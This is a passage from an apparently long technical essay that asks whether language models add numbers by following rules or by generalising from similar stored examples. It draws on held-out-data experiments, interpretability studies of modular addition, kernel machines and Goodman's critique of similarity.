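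Hu and colleagues also removed a square block of examples from the training data of small transformers that add modulo 59. Other researchers had found that such networks learn a trigonometric algorithm. The networks scored 100 per cent when trained on a random 80 per cent of the data, but they made errors inside the square when it was removed, even though more than 80 per cent of the data remained. A network may need examples from the whole range of inputs to learn an algorithm that works across that range.

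### Worked steps turn the hole into triangles

In a further experiment, GPT-2 learned to write out its working one column at a time before answering, a format known as a scratchpad. The scratchpad greatly improved accuracy on squares with a side of 20 or more, but did worse than answering directly on the smallest square.

The holes also became triangles whose long sides follow the boundary where a column begins to carry. GPT-2 could solve 42 + 43, because the units column doesn't carry and 4 + 4 was familiar from other columns. It failed on 47 + 48, which needs the step 4 + 4 + 1, and on 57 + 58, which needs 5 + 5 + 1. If this explanation is right, GPT-2 should solve 44 + 45 but fail on its neighbour 45 + 45, so distance from the training examples no longer determines the result.

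Hu and colleagues still call this case-based reasoning, because the model repeats steps it has seen and cannot adapt them. But the stored cases are now column steps, and there are only 200 of those. Hu and colleagues define a model as rule-based if it needs a small, finite set of unit rules, so the scratchpad model could equally be rule-based and lack a few of those rules.

In *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), a language model with 0.8 billion weights receives one column of a sum at a time and writes the result, while an ordinary program moves it from column to column. Addition involves only 242 possible views of a column, counting blanks. Mohsenvand trained the model on all of them and proved that, if it is right on every view and the program works correctly, it is right on sums of any length. Here, learning every small case amounts to following the rule. The guarantee depends on hiding the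 earlier steps from the model. If the model can read them, as in an ordinary scratchpad, Mohsenvand proves that no finite test can establish that it will always be right.

### Larger models and unfamiliar digits

Larger pretrained models can already do ordinary addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that four models with 7 to 70 billion weights scored 98.5 to 100 per cent on simple sums without fine-tuning for arithmetic. Removing a block of sums from the fine-tuning data would not remove what such models learned about those sums in pretraining. Hu and colleagues therefore used base 9 for their larger models and trained one version of Llama-2-7B from scratch.

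That version answered 30.2 per cent of the removed sums correctly, compared with 92 per cent of the held-out sums in a random split. On a larger dataset, where it scored 100 per cent with a random split, it still failed on much of the removed square. It usually went wrong when both hundreds digits were 4, answering 400 + 400 with 500 instead of 800, for example. Hu and colleagues attribute this error to reliance on close cases such as 400 + 388 = 788. However, 500 is far from 788, and the removed square contained every pair with two hundreds digits of 4. The model therefore seems more likely to have missed the step of adding 4 and 4 in the hundreds column than to have copied the answer to a nearby sum.

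Pretrained Llama-2-7B showed no obvious hole after fine-tuning on base-9 addition. Its errors lay in diagonal bands inside and outside the square. But its accuracy was only 91.9 per cent on four-digit sums and 51.5 per cent on six-digit ones, so it had not learned a rule that works at any length. When the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, the hole returned, although accuracy on the training data was still close to 100 per cent. They conclude that pretraining gives the model knowledge suited to particular tasks and notations, not a general ability to learn rules.

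Hu and colleagues' result for GPT-3.5 supports the case-based account much less than their result for GPT-2. They removed a square covering 18.5 per cent of all pairs from the fine-tuning data, and the model still answered 97.5 per cent of a sample from the square correctly, compared with 99.98 per cent in a random split. They describe the remaining errors as a smaller hole. But about two thirds of the sums in the square involved a pair of hundreds digits that never occurred in that column during fine-tuning, and the model solved most of these. This is much closer to their definition of rule-based reasoning than to GPT-2's failure, whether GPT-3.5 learned the rule during fine-tuning or already knew most of it.

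The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 on learning from a prompt. The prompt contained ten worked examples of base-9 addition, five chosen at random and five that differed from the question in a single digit. Removing the similar examples lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the random ones. The researchers tested only 14 questions, all chosen because worked examples had helped greatly. Similar questions also share most of their column steps, so the model may have needed those steps rather than the answers to similar questions.

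### Making the model recite the rule

Hu and colleagues suspected that the scratchpad fails because it shows the results of each step without explaining them. Their alternative, rule-following fine-tuning, puts a short Python program for column addition in the prompt. The model learns to copy each line of the program before executing it, then record how the line changes the stored digits and the carry.

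The models were trained on sums of one to five digits and tested on longer ones. Llama-2-7B reached 91.1 per cent on nine-digit sums, where the scratchpad scored below 40 per cent. GPT-3.5 learned from 100 examples and exceeded 95 per cent on 12-digit sums. Those examples contain at most 500 columns, which are unlikely to include all 200 possible column steps, so GPT-3.5 must have learned some of its single-digit addition in pretraining.

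Leaving the program out of the prompt made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when the model no longer copied out each line as it worked. Much of the benefit seems to come from writing down smaller steps, with a reminder of what each one does. Most of the remaining errors were slips in basic operations, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one, and errors were more frequent with longer numbers.

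These results show that a model can carry out a rule it has learned to recite, which is easier than discovering the rule from examples. They also come from tests on longer numbers, not on a missing block of examples, so they do not show that the method would let a model add correctly within the missing block.

### Why another transformer followed the rule

The result on the removed block appears to contradict Chan and colleagues' finding, although the two tasks require different things of a model. Their transformers always followed the rule on the missing combination when the labels were stored in the weights, and GPT-2 also stored its sums in its weights.

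In Chan and colleagues' task, one feature determines the label, and the model sees the relevant value of that feature with the correct label throughout training. It can therefore label the missing combination without learning a new fact, as long as it ignores the other feature. A sum depends on both numbers, so 50 gives a different answer with each number added to it. Sums in the removed square need column steps that the training data may not contain.

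The inputs and outputs differ too. Chan and colleagues represented objects as lists of numbers, and the training data included many noisy versions of each feature value, clustered around a centre. A simple boundary along one feature could separate the labels. GPT-2 received its numbers as text and had to learn how they are ordered and what their digits mean. It also had to choose among 199 possible sums instead of a few labels.

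Pretraining does not explain the conflict, because GPT-2 trained from scratch on base-9 addition also left a hole. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference is responsible. One way to find out would be to remove the same square from a task whose answer depends on only one of the two numbers, such as computing 2a from a and b. A hole there would be much stronger evidence against rule learning, since every value of a would still appear in the training data with its correct answer.

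### Repeats and longer numbers

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, repeated the removed-square test with a standard transformer and a modified one whose attention layers include sine and cosine features. They report that the modification reduces the holes, which they interpret as a move towards learning rules. A kernel account could explain the improvement equally well, because periodic features can make distant numbers count as similar and so give a missing sum more useful neighbours.

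A transformer can see every column step in training and still fail to add longer numbers. Shintani trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 two-digit sums, and it answered 92 per cent of them correctly. When the same sums were written with extra zeros, as in 049 + 007, it answered 0.08 per cent correctly. Training on both formats raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44 per cent, but accuracy on genuine three-digit sums was still zero when nothing carried into the hundreds. The model had learned steps tied to particular positions in the text.

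*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a task on which nearest-neighbour, kernel and Gaussian-process predictors must get the held-out cases wrong, and reports that a small transformer gets them right. In a second task, the transformer works out the effect of a pair of operations that never appeared together in its training data. These experiments show that transformers can go beyond interpolation, but they do not show that GPT-2 did so in the removed square.

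Other architectures can add far longer numbers with the right training. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba and LSTM models, which process text through a running memory, to do long addition with tools. The demonstrations used five-digit numbers, and the trained models added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly.

In 2025, large commercial models were less reliable when they had to give only the answer. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on numbers of 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini that could run code, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

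Between 63 and 92 per cent of those three models' errors fitted one of two patterns. The model either lined up the two numbers incorrectly or made a carrying error, by carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. The carrying errors seemed to occur largely independently of one another, so a model with a 1 per cent chance of error at each column adding up to 9 or 10 would get a sum with 15 such columns right about 86 per cent of the time. Both patterns look like slips in column addition rather than answers taken from similar sums.

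The strongest newer models, set to reason at length, do much better. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave language models sums of up to 1,000 digits, with up to 32,768 tokens for their reasoning and answer. The prompt asked only for the exact result, and the paper treats tool use as a separate approach. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 20 at each length for five of the models.

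| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

Stored examples of whole sums could not explain the results in the first column. There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, so a random pair will almost never have a close neighbour in any training set. If these models rely on stored cases, the cases must be much smaller, such as single columns of digits or short groups of digits.

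Most of the failures by Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral at 1,000 digits came from running out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every answer well within the token limit. Their few wrong sums differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits.

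## What trained models compute when they add

Removing training examples shows which sums a model gets wrong, but different ways of adding can produce the same errors. GPT-2's failures in the removed square could come from missing column steps or from missing neighbours. Researchers can also look inside a trained model, work out what it computes, and change parts of the computation to check. They have done this most fully for small networks that add modulo a fixed number p.

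### Adding by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of all sums modulo 113 and found that it turns numbers into angles. A clock does the same for sums modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 300° plus 90° is a full turn plus 30°.

For a frequency k, the network represents a number a by the point (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)) on a circle. It then combines the points for a and b using two identities:

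cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

The result is the point for a + b. Finally, the network takes the dot product of this point with the point for each possible answer c, and adds up the results for several frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the correct answer is 1. With k = 1, the point for 3 is (−0.90, 0.43) and the point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97). The identities combine them into (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for 1. The table gives the score of each answer.

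| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answers are those off by one, but with all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores the same. The transformer used five of the 56 possible frequencies. If it weighted them equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answers one above and one below it would each score −1.97.

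The last step is a comparison. The network uses a dot product to measure how similar the combined input is to each of the 113 possible answers, not to stored sums. The comparison picks the right answer because the space encodes the rule and the network has already combined a and b.

A smoother over stored sums could use the same space. If it used every frequency and gave a stored sum a′ + b′ the weight ½ + Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − a′ − b′)/p), stored sums with the same answer as the query would have weight p/2 and all others would have weight zero. With 30 per cent of the data, each answer has about 34 stored sums, so this smoother would also be right almost every time, and measuring accuracy alone would not distinguish it from the rotation method.

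Nanda and colleagues therefore tested the mechanism by removing parts of it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores significantly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they removed ten directions from the feed-forward layer's activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. A memorised list of sums should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should raise the loss only slightly.

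The same test shows when the network stopped memorising. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it fitted the training sums without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them harmed its answers to the training sums more and more, although its loss on new sums hardly changed. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only after that, as a training penalty on large weights removed what was left of the memorised solution. The network moved from something like lookup to an algorithm while its answers to the training sums stayed correct.

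### Another algorithm with the same answers

Multiplying sines and cosines is not the only way to add angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a transformer to add modulo 59 with its attention weights held constant. It averages the points for a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies inside the circle and is closer to the centre when the two points are further apart, so the score has an extra factor:

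score(c) = Σₖ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. With k = 1, the new formula gives the correct answer scores of 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively, whereas the old formula gives it 1 every time. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network and found that the new formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the old one.

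With one circle, the averaging network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. A standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference in this way. The averaging network's errors at those differences come from the positions of a and b on the circle, not from their distance to training examples, so they are not evidence of exemplar-based generalisation.

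The algorithm a network learns depends on its design and training settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier results in which one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency (as in the last column of the table above), while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The trigonometric method also appears outside transformers trained on symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

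### Helices in pretrained language models

Networks trained only on modular addition may be a poor guide to models trained on text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B do ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each model's vector for a number lies close to a generalised helix, with one coordinate that grows with the number and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10, for example, encodes the last digit.

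A good fit does not show that a model uses the helix, so researchers tested this by changing the model's vectors. Suppose GPT-J is processing 20 + 59, and a researcher replaces its vector for 20 with the fitted helix for 36. If the model adds using the helix, its score for the answer 95 should rise. In such tests, the helix raised the score of the new sum by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector for the new number. The helix has only nine coordinates, while the vector has 4,096. The best general-purpose summary with nine coordinates raised the score by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09.

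At the equals sign, GPT-J's vector resembles the helix for a + b. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to that position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by rotation, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied.

However, they could not isolate the operation that turns two helices into a third. Trigonometric identities would produce the third helix, but so might a table with an entry for each pair of last digits, combined with an estimate of the total. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence about which quantities the model uses than about how it combines them. The four circles are also not enough on their own, because they all repeat every 100, so 95 and 195 fall at the same point on each.

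The helix may not cover other kinds of arithmetic either. It did worse than the general-purpose summary on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

### Overlapping rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had also analysed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. In their view, the models combine many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than carrying out a single algorithm or memorising whole sums.

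The researchers first found the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. When they replaced the activity of everything else with its average, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance. Within the feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. The researchers recorded which problems activated each neuron, and a program matched 91 per cent of these neurons to patterns such as "the first number is even".

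One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of all answers in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised those of numbers from 140 to 165, 158 would be the only answer supported by all three, even though no neuron had stored the calculation or could find the answer alone.

To test this explanation, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on the problems that type's rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and less on other problems. They also switched off neurons from several rules that apply to the same problem. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

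These results are evidence against the idea that the model looks up whole sums in a table, because each neuron contributes to a large class of problems. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it uses an algorithm. A program that added column by column and lost its entry for 6 + 9 would also fail only on the sums that use that entry. The neuron labels are also approximate, because the labelling program matched a neuron to a rule when the neuron's pattern overlapped the rule by more than 60 per cent.

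In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, so the model's errors did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer when the model was wrong.

The helix and the heuristics could describe the same neurons. A neuron whose input follows a wave with a period of 10 in a + b will respond to sums with a particular last digit, and one whose input follows a wave with a longer period will respond to a range of sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons followed waves, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nikankin and colleagues think these periodic features are only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods the models use.

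*Modular Arithmetic* reports another division of the work, in which separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer independently and in parallel. That makes carrying harder to explain. In 36 + 59, the tens digit is 9 instead of 8 because the units add up to more than 9, so the tens group must get this information without waiting for the units group to finish.

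*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) illustrates one difficulty with a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Directly decoding the activity of two attention heads in the circuit gives a strong signal for an output token, but the paper classes these heads as causally redundant. It keeps them in the circuit to test whether an automated explainer can tell a suggestive signal from a cause.

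### An estimate and a last digit

*Modular Arithmetic* also cites work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found two parallel paths for addition in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the size of the sum and the other finds its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The second uses features that act like entries in a table, where numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

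This method never has to carry explicitly. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to the wrong answer, 85.

The first path resembles smoothing because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs and is only roughly right. The second is a lookup over pairs of digits, of which there are only 100. Together they can give exact answers to sums the model has never seen, provided the first path's estimate is good enough.

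The evidence comes partly from an approximation of the model, described in *Circuit Tracing*, that replaces the feed-forward layers with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. The researchers therefore checked some of their conclusions by intervening on the model itself. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one academic citation, the journal's volume number ends in 6 and the year before its founding ends in 9, and the model predicts 1995 as the year of publication. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses this table entry to add. A memory of the citation would not explain that change.

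When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. The researchers found no sign of that method in the features it had used, so its description was not a reliable guide to its calculation.

### A kernel machine that learns what to compare

The trigonometric method might seem to require a neural network. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, showed that a kernel machine can learn modular addition if it can revise its measure of similarity. They used an existing algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine. One of their kernels is

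K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²

where the matrix M determines how much each combination of input coordinates counts. M starts as the identity matrix, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) so that it reproduces every training label exactly.
2. Calculate the gradient of f at each training input and average the outer products: G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ. If f has several outputs, add up their contributions.
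3. Replace M with the square root of G and return to step 1.

G is large in the directions that affect the output most. In the doubling example with the irrelevant second number, ridge regression gives coefficients of 1.69 and 0.22, so G weights the first number about 60 times as heavily as the second, and the next fit would almost ignore the second.

For addition modulo 61, each input is a list of 122 entries, all zero except one that marks a and one that marks b. The first pass, with M equal to the identity, is kernel regression with a fixed kernel. It fits the training sums perfectly but gets almost every new sum wrong.

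The reason is that this kernel only counts how many numbers two sums have in the same position. Modulo 7, it gives 3 + 5 a similarity of 1 to 3 + 6, which has a different answer, and 0 to 4 + 4, which has the same answer. A sum that shares exactly one number with the query can never have the same answer, so the stored examples that the kernel rates as most similar always have the wrong answer. The Gaussian kernel that Mallinar and colleagues also tested has the same problem, because the distance between two inputs depends only on how many numbers differ.

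Accuracy on new sums hardly changed for about eight passes, then rose to 100 per cent within a few more. The error on the training sums was zero throughout, so it could not be used to predict the jump. But M had been changing steadily from the start. The part of M that links first numbers to second numbers was becoming circulant, meaning its entries depend only on the difference between row and column, modulo 61.

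This structure makes sums with the same answer similar. If a query a + b and a stored sum a′ + b′ have no number in common, their similarity depends on two entries of the circulant part, those for the differences a′ − b and a − b′. These differences are equal exactly when the two sums have the same answer. Suppose every entry is randomly 1 or −1, and ignore the rest of M. If the answers match, the two entries are the same one, so the similarity is always (±2)² = 4. If the answers differ, the similarity is 4 or 0, averaging 2. The kernel machine can then fit its coefficients to sharpen this contrast.

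The argument does not depend on which circulant matrix the algorithm finds. Mallinar and colleagues confirmed this by transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix and fitting an ordinary Gaussian kernel once. This fixed kernel learned modular addition and did better than the machine that had to find its own features. A fixed kernel can therefore learn this task if someone supplies suitable features, but it cannot discover them from the data.

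They also proved that the fitted kernel machine computes the same function as a version of Nanda and colleagues' trigonometric algorithm that uses every frequency, provided the training data include all possible sums and each answer has a suitable circulant matrix. The two agree even on inputs that do not represent whole numbers. The proof doesn't establish that the trained machine computes this function, because it covers hand-built matrices and complete data, whereas the experiments used one learned matrix and a fraction of the sums. It does show that a weighted sum over stored examples and the trigonometric algorithm can be the same predictor, which matters for whether a kernel account is deflationary.

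Neural networks appear to learn similar features. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on the same task and found circulant structure in their first-layer weights. This structure also developed before accuracy on new sums improved. When trained on 17.5 per cent of the data, such networks did not reach perfect accuracy within 3,000 passes on the ordinary inputs, but they reached it within several hundred on inputs transformed by a random circulant matrix.

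## Whether similarity in a learned feature space is a deflationary account

A kernel machine and the trigonometric algorithm can be the same predictor on modular addition, so a model that a kernel machine describes accurately may still be following a rule. Even so, people often cite such descriptions as reasons to think a model's abilities are less impressive than they look.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) define deflationism as the view that no attribution of mental states or capacities to language models is accurate or appropriate. They examine two ways of arguing for it. The robustness strategy points to tasks that a model fails but that any system with the capacity in question should pass. The etiological strategy weakens the case for a mental explanation of the model's behaviour by offering another causal explanation. Averaging over stored examples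 is one such explanation.

### The argument and its proponents

The deflationary argument from kernels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model's outputs are averages of the answers attached to stored examples, weighted by similarity.
2. A system that only computes such averages does not grasp the rule behind the examples.
3. Real competence at the task requires a grasp of the rule.
4. Therefore the model's competence is only apparent.

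Domingos and the computer scientist François Chollet both make arguments close to this one. Domingos describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and uses it for prediction through a similarity function, and he concludes that trained networks are approximately kernel machines. He draws no conclusion about understanding, and the kernel machines he describes predict from a weighted sum over training examples rather than an average.

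His theorem also applies too broadly to support the argument. It holds for any differentiable model trained by gradient descent, including the one-weight model f(x) = wx that learned to double its input. If a kernel machine could not have a rule, that model would not have one, even though it computes y = 2x.

Chollet comes closer to the full argument in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, where he tells readers never to expect "anything more than crude interpolation between its training samples" from a deep learning model. He means interpolation along a learned surface. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits does not usually produce a digit, but a network can learn a surface on which the points between them look like digits.

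In a later chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet calls transformers an "interpolative database". He also warns against believing that neural networks understand their tasks, "at least not in a way that would make sense to us". In his account, the database holds small programs as well as facts. If a user asks how to sort a list and wants the answer in the style of a pirate, the model retrieves the sorting method and then a program for changing the style. This account is much broader than averaging the labels of examples, so experiments on label averaging are only loosely relevant to it.

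Chollet gives addition as an example of a rule that transformers do not learn. He argues that they guess sums by interpolating, because a fixed chain of continuous operations is poorly suited to discrete steps such as carrying. He puts the accuracy of leading models at about 70 per cent. But some networks learn modular addition by rotation, using only continuous operations. The accuracy figure is also out of date for the strongest models in Mohsenvand's tests.

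Those models could reason at length before answering, and Chollet makes an exception for systems that search or train while they work on a problem. He says OpenAI's o3 showed "signs of genuine fluid intelligence". His argument is therefore mainly about networks that answer directly.

### Kernels that already contain the answer

Two constructions show that, with no limits on the choice of kernel, combining stored examples by similarity can amount to following a rule, which the argument assumes is impossible.

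For a kernel machine, take any function f and one stored input x₁ for which f(x₁) is not zero. Define the kernel as K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′). Then

f(x) = α K(x, x₁), where α = 1/f(x₁)

The machine reproduces f exactly for every input. K meets the strict definition of a kernel because it is a dot product in a feature space whose only dimension is f. If f is the doubling rule, f(x) = 2x, and the only stored example is (3, 6), then the kernel score between 5 and 3 is 10 × 6 = 60 and α is 1/6, so the machine returns 10 for the input 5. The construction also works for a program that returns 1 for valid proofs and 0 for invalid ones, provided the stored example is a valid proof.

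With one stored example, a smoother can only return that example's label, so it needs a different kernel. One such kernel, K, is 1 if a rule gives the same answer for both inputs, and 0 otherwise. For addition modulo 7, the smoother then needs to store only the seven sums from 0 + 0 to 0 + 6. For the query 3 + 5, only 0 + 1 has any weight, so the smoother returns the correct answer, 1. Averaging labels in this way gets all 49 sums right, but only because every possible answer is among the stored labels.

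Training can produce a feature space with the same effect as these kernels, such as the trigonometric one for modular addition when it includes every frequency. This is a reply to proponents of the deflationary argument who might object that the kernels are a trick, since whoever writes them down must already know the rule.

The argument's second premise is false if any kernel is allowed, because some weighted averages do follow the rule. Excluding kernels that contain the rule makes the second premise more plausible, but the first premise then becomes an empirical claim that researchers must establish for each model and task.

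### Goodman's objection to similarity

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for similarity in general. He shows that counting shared properties can't make one pair of things more similar than another if membership of any class counts as a property, because every pair then shares the same number. In a world of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the class of those two and the class of all three. In a world of n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes.

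Someone therefore has to choose which properties matter, and the choice depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares more about its weight and the passengers about its destination and owner.

Naming the property that two things share removes the ambiguity but makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Saying that two things are similar in both being red just means that both are red. Goodman concludes that "is similar to" works as "little more than a blank to be filled". Suppose someone explains a model's answer of 10 by saying that the model treats the query as similar to the stored doubling problems. If the query and the stored problems are similar because the correct output is always twice the input, the explanation relies on the doubling rule.

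Goodman makes the same point about prediction. Any new data point resembles the earlier ones in that some curve passes through all of them. The pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie on y = 2x, which gives 10 at x = 5. They also lie on y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which gives 34. Resemblance to the stored pairs does not favour 10 over 34 until someone specifies which curves count.

Psychologists have made a related objection. *Respects for Similarity* quotes Murphy and Medin, who argued in 1985 that the selection of attributes provides the explanation, and that similarity is at least as much a result of conceptual coherence as a cause of it. *It Simply Does Not Add Up* argues that there is no good way to combine similarities in different respects into one overall similarity.

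A kernel account can answer part of this criticism, because a kernel assigns a definite score to every pair of inputs and so fills in what Goodman said a bare claim of similarity leaves blank. The kernel need not be the one correct way of combining respects of similarity, as long as it describes how a particular model combines them. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) defends the concept more generally, drawing on later work in psychology to argue that Goodman's critique contained valuable insights but does not justify dismissing similarity.

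Goodman allows that if many laboratory methods produce closely matching maps of sensory qualities, distance on the map can serve as a standard measure of similarity under those conditions. Researchers could look for the same agreement between a model's attention weights and the distances between its internal vectors. Agreement would show that the kernel is not an artefact of one method, but it would not explain why the model gives weight to some features and not others.

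### When a kernel account has content

A kernel account makes a substantial claim about a model if it meets three criteria:

- **Fixed in advance:** researchers choose or measure the kernel without using the answers that it is meant to explain.
- **Simple:** they can compute the kernel without applying the rule that the model appears to follow.
- **Predicts errors:** the kernel implies particular wrong answers that a system following the rule would not give.

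A model's prompt might list the years from 1901 to 2000, each labelled "leap" or "common", and the model then labels the years from 2001 to 2400. One proposal is that it smooths over the stored years, using a kernel that matches years with the same last two digits. This kernel gives the right answer for 397 of the 400 years. It mislabels 2100, 2200 and 2300 as leap years because it matches them with 2000, which was a leap year, although most years ending in 00 are common.

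This kernel and a rule could both achieve high accuracy, so to distinguish them the experimenter changes one label in the prompt, marking 1936 as "common". The table shows what each account predicts.

| Account | 2023 | 2036 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest stored year | leap | leap | leap |
| Stored year with the same last two digits | common | common | leap |
| Rule that every fourth year is a leap year | common | leap | leap |
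| Full calendar rule | common | leap | common |
| Kernel of 1 if the full rule treats both years alike, otherwise 0 | common | leap | common |

Suppose the model answers "common", "common" and "leap". The last-two-digits kernel then meets all three criteria, provided the researchers proposed it before seeing these answers. It is simple, because comparing the last two digits requires no knowledge of the calendar. It also predicts the mistake on 2036, which neither rule does. The deflationary conclusion is therefore justified, and the model's high accuracy does not show that it knows the leap-year rule.

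The closest-year kernel is also simple and fixed in advance. It makes testable predictions, and the experiment refutes the ones about 2023 and 2036.

The kernel in the last row fails the test of simplicity because computing it requires the full rule, and its predictions are identical to that rule's. If researchers found this kernel by measuring the model's internal vectors, they would learn something about the model. But the finding would not be deflationary, because it would show that the model's feature space already encodes the rule.

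The successful kernel compares only the last two digits, which works well because the earlier digits matter only for years that end in 00. The smoother does not explain how the model came to ignore the earlier digits, so part of the model's competence lies in the features it uses.

### An exemplar account tested on GPT-J

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested an account that comes close to meeting these criteria. They studied how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns ending in -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able strongly favour -ity and those in -ish take -ness, so a rule and a comparison with stored words predict the same nouns for these adjectives. Adjectives in -ive and -ous vary more, so they are a better test.

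The researchers fitted a rule-learning model and an exemplar model, the generalised context model, to words from GPT-J's training text. They compared both models' choices with GPT-J's on 50 invented adjectives of each type. They did not fit either model to GPT-J's answers, so the comparison tested whether the models could predict those answers.

For -ous adjectives, the best exemplar model matched GPT-J 70.3 per cent of the time, compared with 65.7 per cent for the best rule model. For -ive adjectives, the figures were 68.8 and 66.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The exemplar model did best when it counted every occurrence of a word in the text. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule model predicted -ity, but this exemplar model predicted -ness, which GPT-J also favoured. The training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity"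 only 26 times.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J uses rules for this task. Their comparison on invented words does not support so strong a conclusion, because they tested only one kind of rule learner and its scores were close to those of the exemplar models. The best exemplar model also mispredicted about 30 per cent of the choices between two endings, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. However, they also found that GPT-J's preferences depended on the frequency of individual words even for regular adjectives, which an exemplar account predicts and a rule does not.

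### If people also generalise from examples

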